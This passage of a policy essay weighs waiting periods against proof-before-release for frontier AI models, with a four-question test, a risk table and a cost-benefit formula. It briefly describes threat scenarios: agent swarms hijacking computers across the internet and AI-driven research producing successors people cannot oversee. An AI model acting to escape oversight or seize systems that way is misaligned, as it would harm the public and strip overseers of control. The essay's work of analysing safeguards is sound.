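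A waiting period also doesn't require proof, because it ends when the days run out unless the agency steps in, whereas a hold point lasts until somebody accepts the evidence. Amodei comes closer to requiring proof first when he suggests blocking models that reach certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, because he thinks judging whether a model is safe enough would lead to endless disputes.

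### Who would check

Outsiders can't easily verify either of Anthropic's measures. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The post accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

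In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, LessWrong contributor annawang (2026) suggests a way to make such a rule checkable. A developer would send an outside auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Nobody could then use that version internally, except to test its safety, until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

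Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body, which OpenAI confirmed on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A government agency supervises FINRA, but the three companies plan to launch their body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The body could write common thresholds, but it would be judging the companies that founded it.

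Governments have done little to fill the gap. The White House accord that leading American developers signed in September is voluntary. In November Canada, France and four other countries joined ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in a declaration that promises some independent testing and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed, and that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls on Congress to create an expert agency that could require safety testing, so that officials don't have to restrict models through laws written for other purposes, as they did with Fable 5.

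Mandatory testing could still accomplish little. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk reports but can't see how to write the requirement to prevent a company from meeting it with a worthless document. He asks who would decide whether a report is good enough, a question Amodei's outline leaves partly open.

### Four questions for each step

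A developer or regulator could decide whether proof must come first by asking four questions about the next step:

1. How bad is the worst credible result of this one step?
2. Can anybody undo it?
3. Would somebody notice it in time?
4. Can the developer test for it safely somewhere else?

A result is credible if someone can describe a route to it from the abilities the model has shown, allowing a margin for abilities that tests have missed. OpenAI's legal threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses could mark a severe result. If all credible results fall below that threshold, the developer can release the model in steps and learn from use. If any are above it, learning from use is defensible only if somebody would notice the harm early and could undo it. Otherwise, proof must come before the release step.

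If the model can be tested safely, the developer runs the tests and shows the results to someone who can refuse the release. If it can't, the developer has to make the step smaller by restricting what the model can do, not just how many people use it. If no smaller step is safe enough, the developer has to stop.

| Step | Worst credible result | Undo? | Noticed in time? | Safe test elsewhere? | What the rule requires |
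|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot update | Serious harm to some users | Mostly not for those harmed, but rollback stops it spreading | Usually within days | Partly | Staged release with rollback |
| Model strong at cyberattack | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Partly | Unreliably | Yes, if the test setting is sealed | Proof before internal use with tools, and again before release |
| Open weights with biological skill | An epidemic | No | Probably not | Partly, with harmless stand-in tasks | Proof before publication |
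| AI doing AI research | Successors that people can't oversee | Perhaps not | Doubtful | Poorly | Proof before each new model joins the research |

A chatbot update can reach the threshold for severe harm simply because so many people use it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in 2025, so if flattery led one in a million of them into grave harm, that would be 500 people. But the harm would happen over weeks, so a developer that measured harm as well as popularity could stop most of it. Requiring complete proof of safety before release would add little, since the fault showed up only when many people used the model.

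The estimate for cyberattack, hundreds of billions of dollars, comes from Amodei (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). He warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, but the break-in at Hugging Face makes it harder to dismiss. Under the rule, OpenAI would have had to prove that its test environments were sealed before it let such agents use tools. It could then release the model to defenders first, since they are also harmed if nobody finds the flaws.

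For open weights, the proof has to cover the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. If that version can do little that existing models can't, the worst credible harm from release is small and the developer can publish the weights.

Automated AI research is the hardest case. OpenAI can establish that its Critical threshold has been reached by observing progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months, but it would then recognise the threshold months late. METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites estimates, based on interviews with researchers, that automation could make progress two to 20 times as fast. A company also cannot fully rehearse the danger elsewhere, because the research is already happening inside it. It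 can, however, show that people, or older models they trust, can check the new model's work. A waiting period is useful if it ends only when the company has shown this.

### Rivals and delayed benefits

The most common objection is that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each American generation waited 90 days and Chinese developers didn't wait at all, a six-month lead would last two generations at most. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress also slows China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy or steal. That seems plausible, but it wouldn't provide the years that Lifland thinks are necessary, so he wants an international agreement.

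The answers to the four questions don't depend on what rivals do, but how much good the developer does by waiting alone does depend on it, which is an argument for a law that covers all developers.

Delay also costs the people whom a safe model would have helped. Waiting for proof is worth it if

p × f × H > C,

where p is the chance that the step causes the severe harm, f is the share of that chance that the proof would remove, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose proof takes three months, each month costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, the harm would be $300 billion and proof would halve the risk. Waiting is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. If the worst result were $1 billion, waiting would never be worthwhile. The formula needs a probability that nobody knows and a price for lives, so it can't settle a dispute. It does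 show why the same delay can be wasteful for a chatbot and sensible for a model that can hack.

### Incumbents and late thresholds

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating leading laboratories lets established companies write the rules and keep others out. As quoted by Freedom Bunker, he also objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials with the power to stop a model. The four questions give small companies some protection, because they concern what a model can do, and most start-ups' products would never need proof before release. The objection is stronger against a standards body run by the three biggest developers. Publishing the thresholds, giving reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals would partly answer it. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

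Thresholds are also hard to set before anyone has crossed them. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, observes that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, and that waiting until its risks are well understood could mean waiting too long. Pachocki's account of abilities appearing without warning supports this. A developer can reduce the problem by testing a model throughout training, so that it gains less ability between tests, and by treating a threshold as crossed whenever the developer can't rule out that it has been.

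Developers will also have to revise the thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which companies should release, criticise and improve. He accepts that mature industries such as nuclear power don't work this way, but expects that equally rigorous methods for AI could take decades to develop. A company can improve its rules by trial and error without taking the same approach to a dangerous model, provided it keeps the old threshold in force until it has evidence for the new one.
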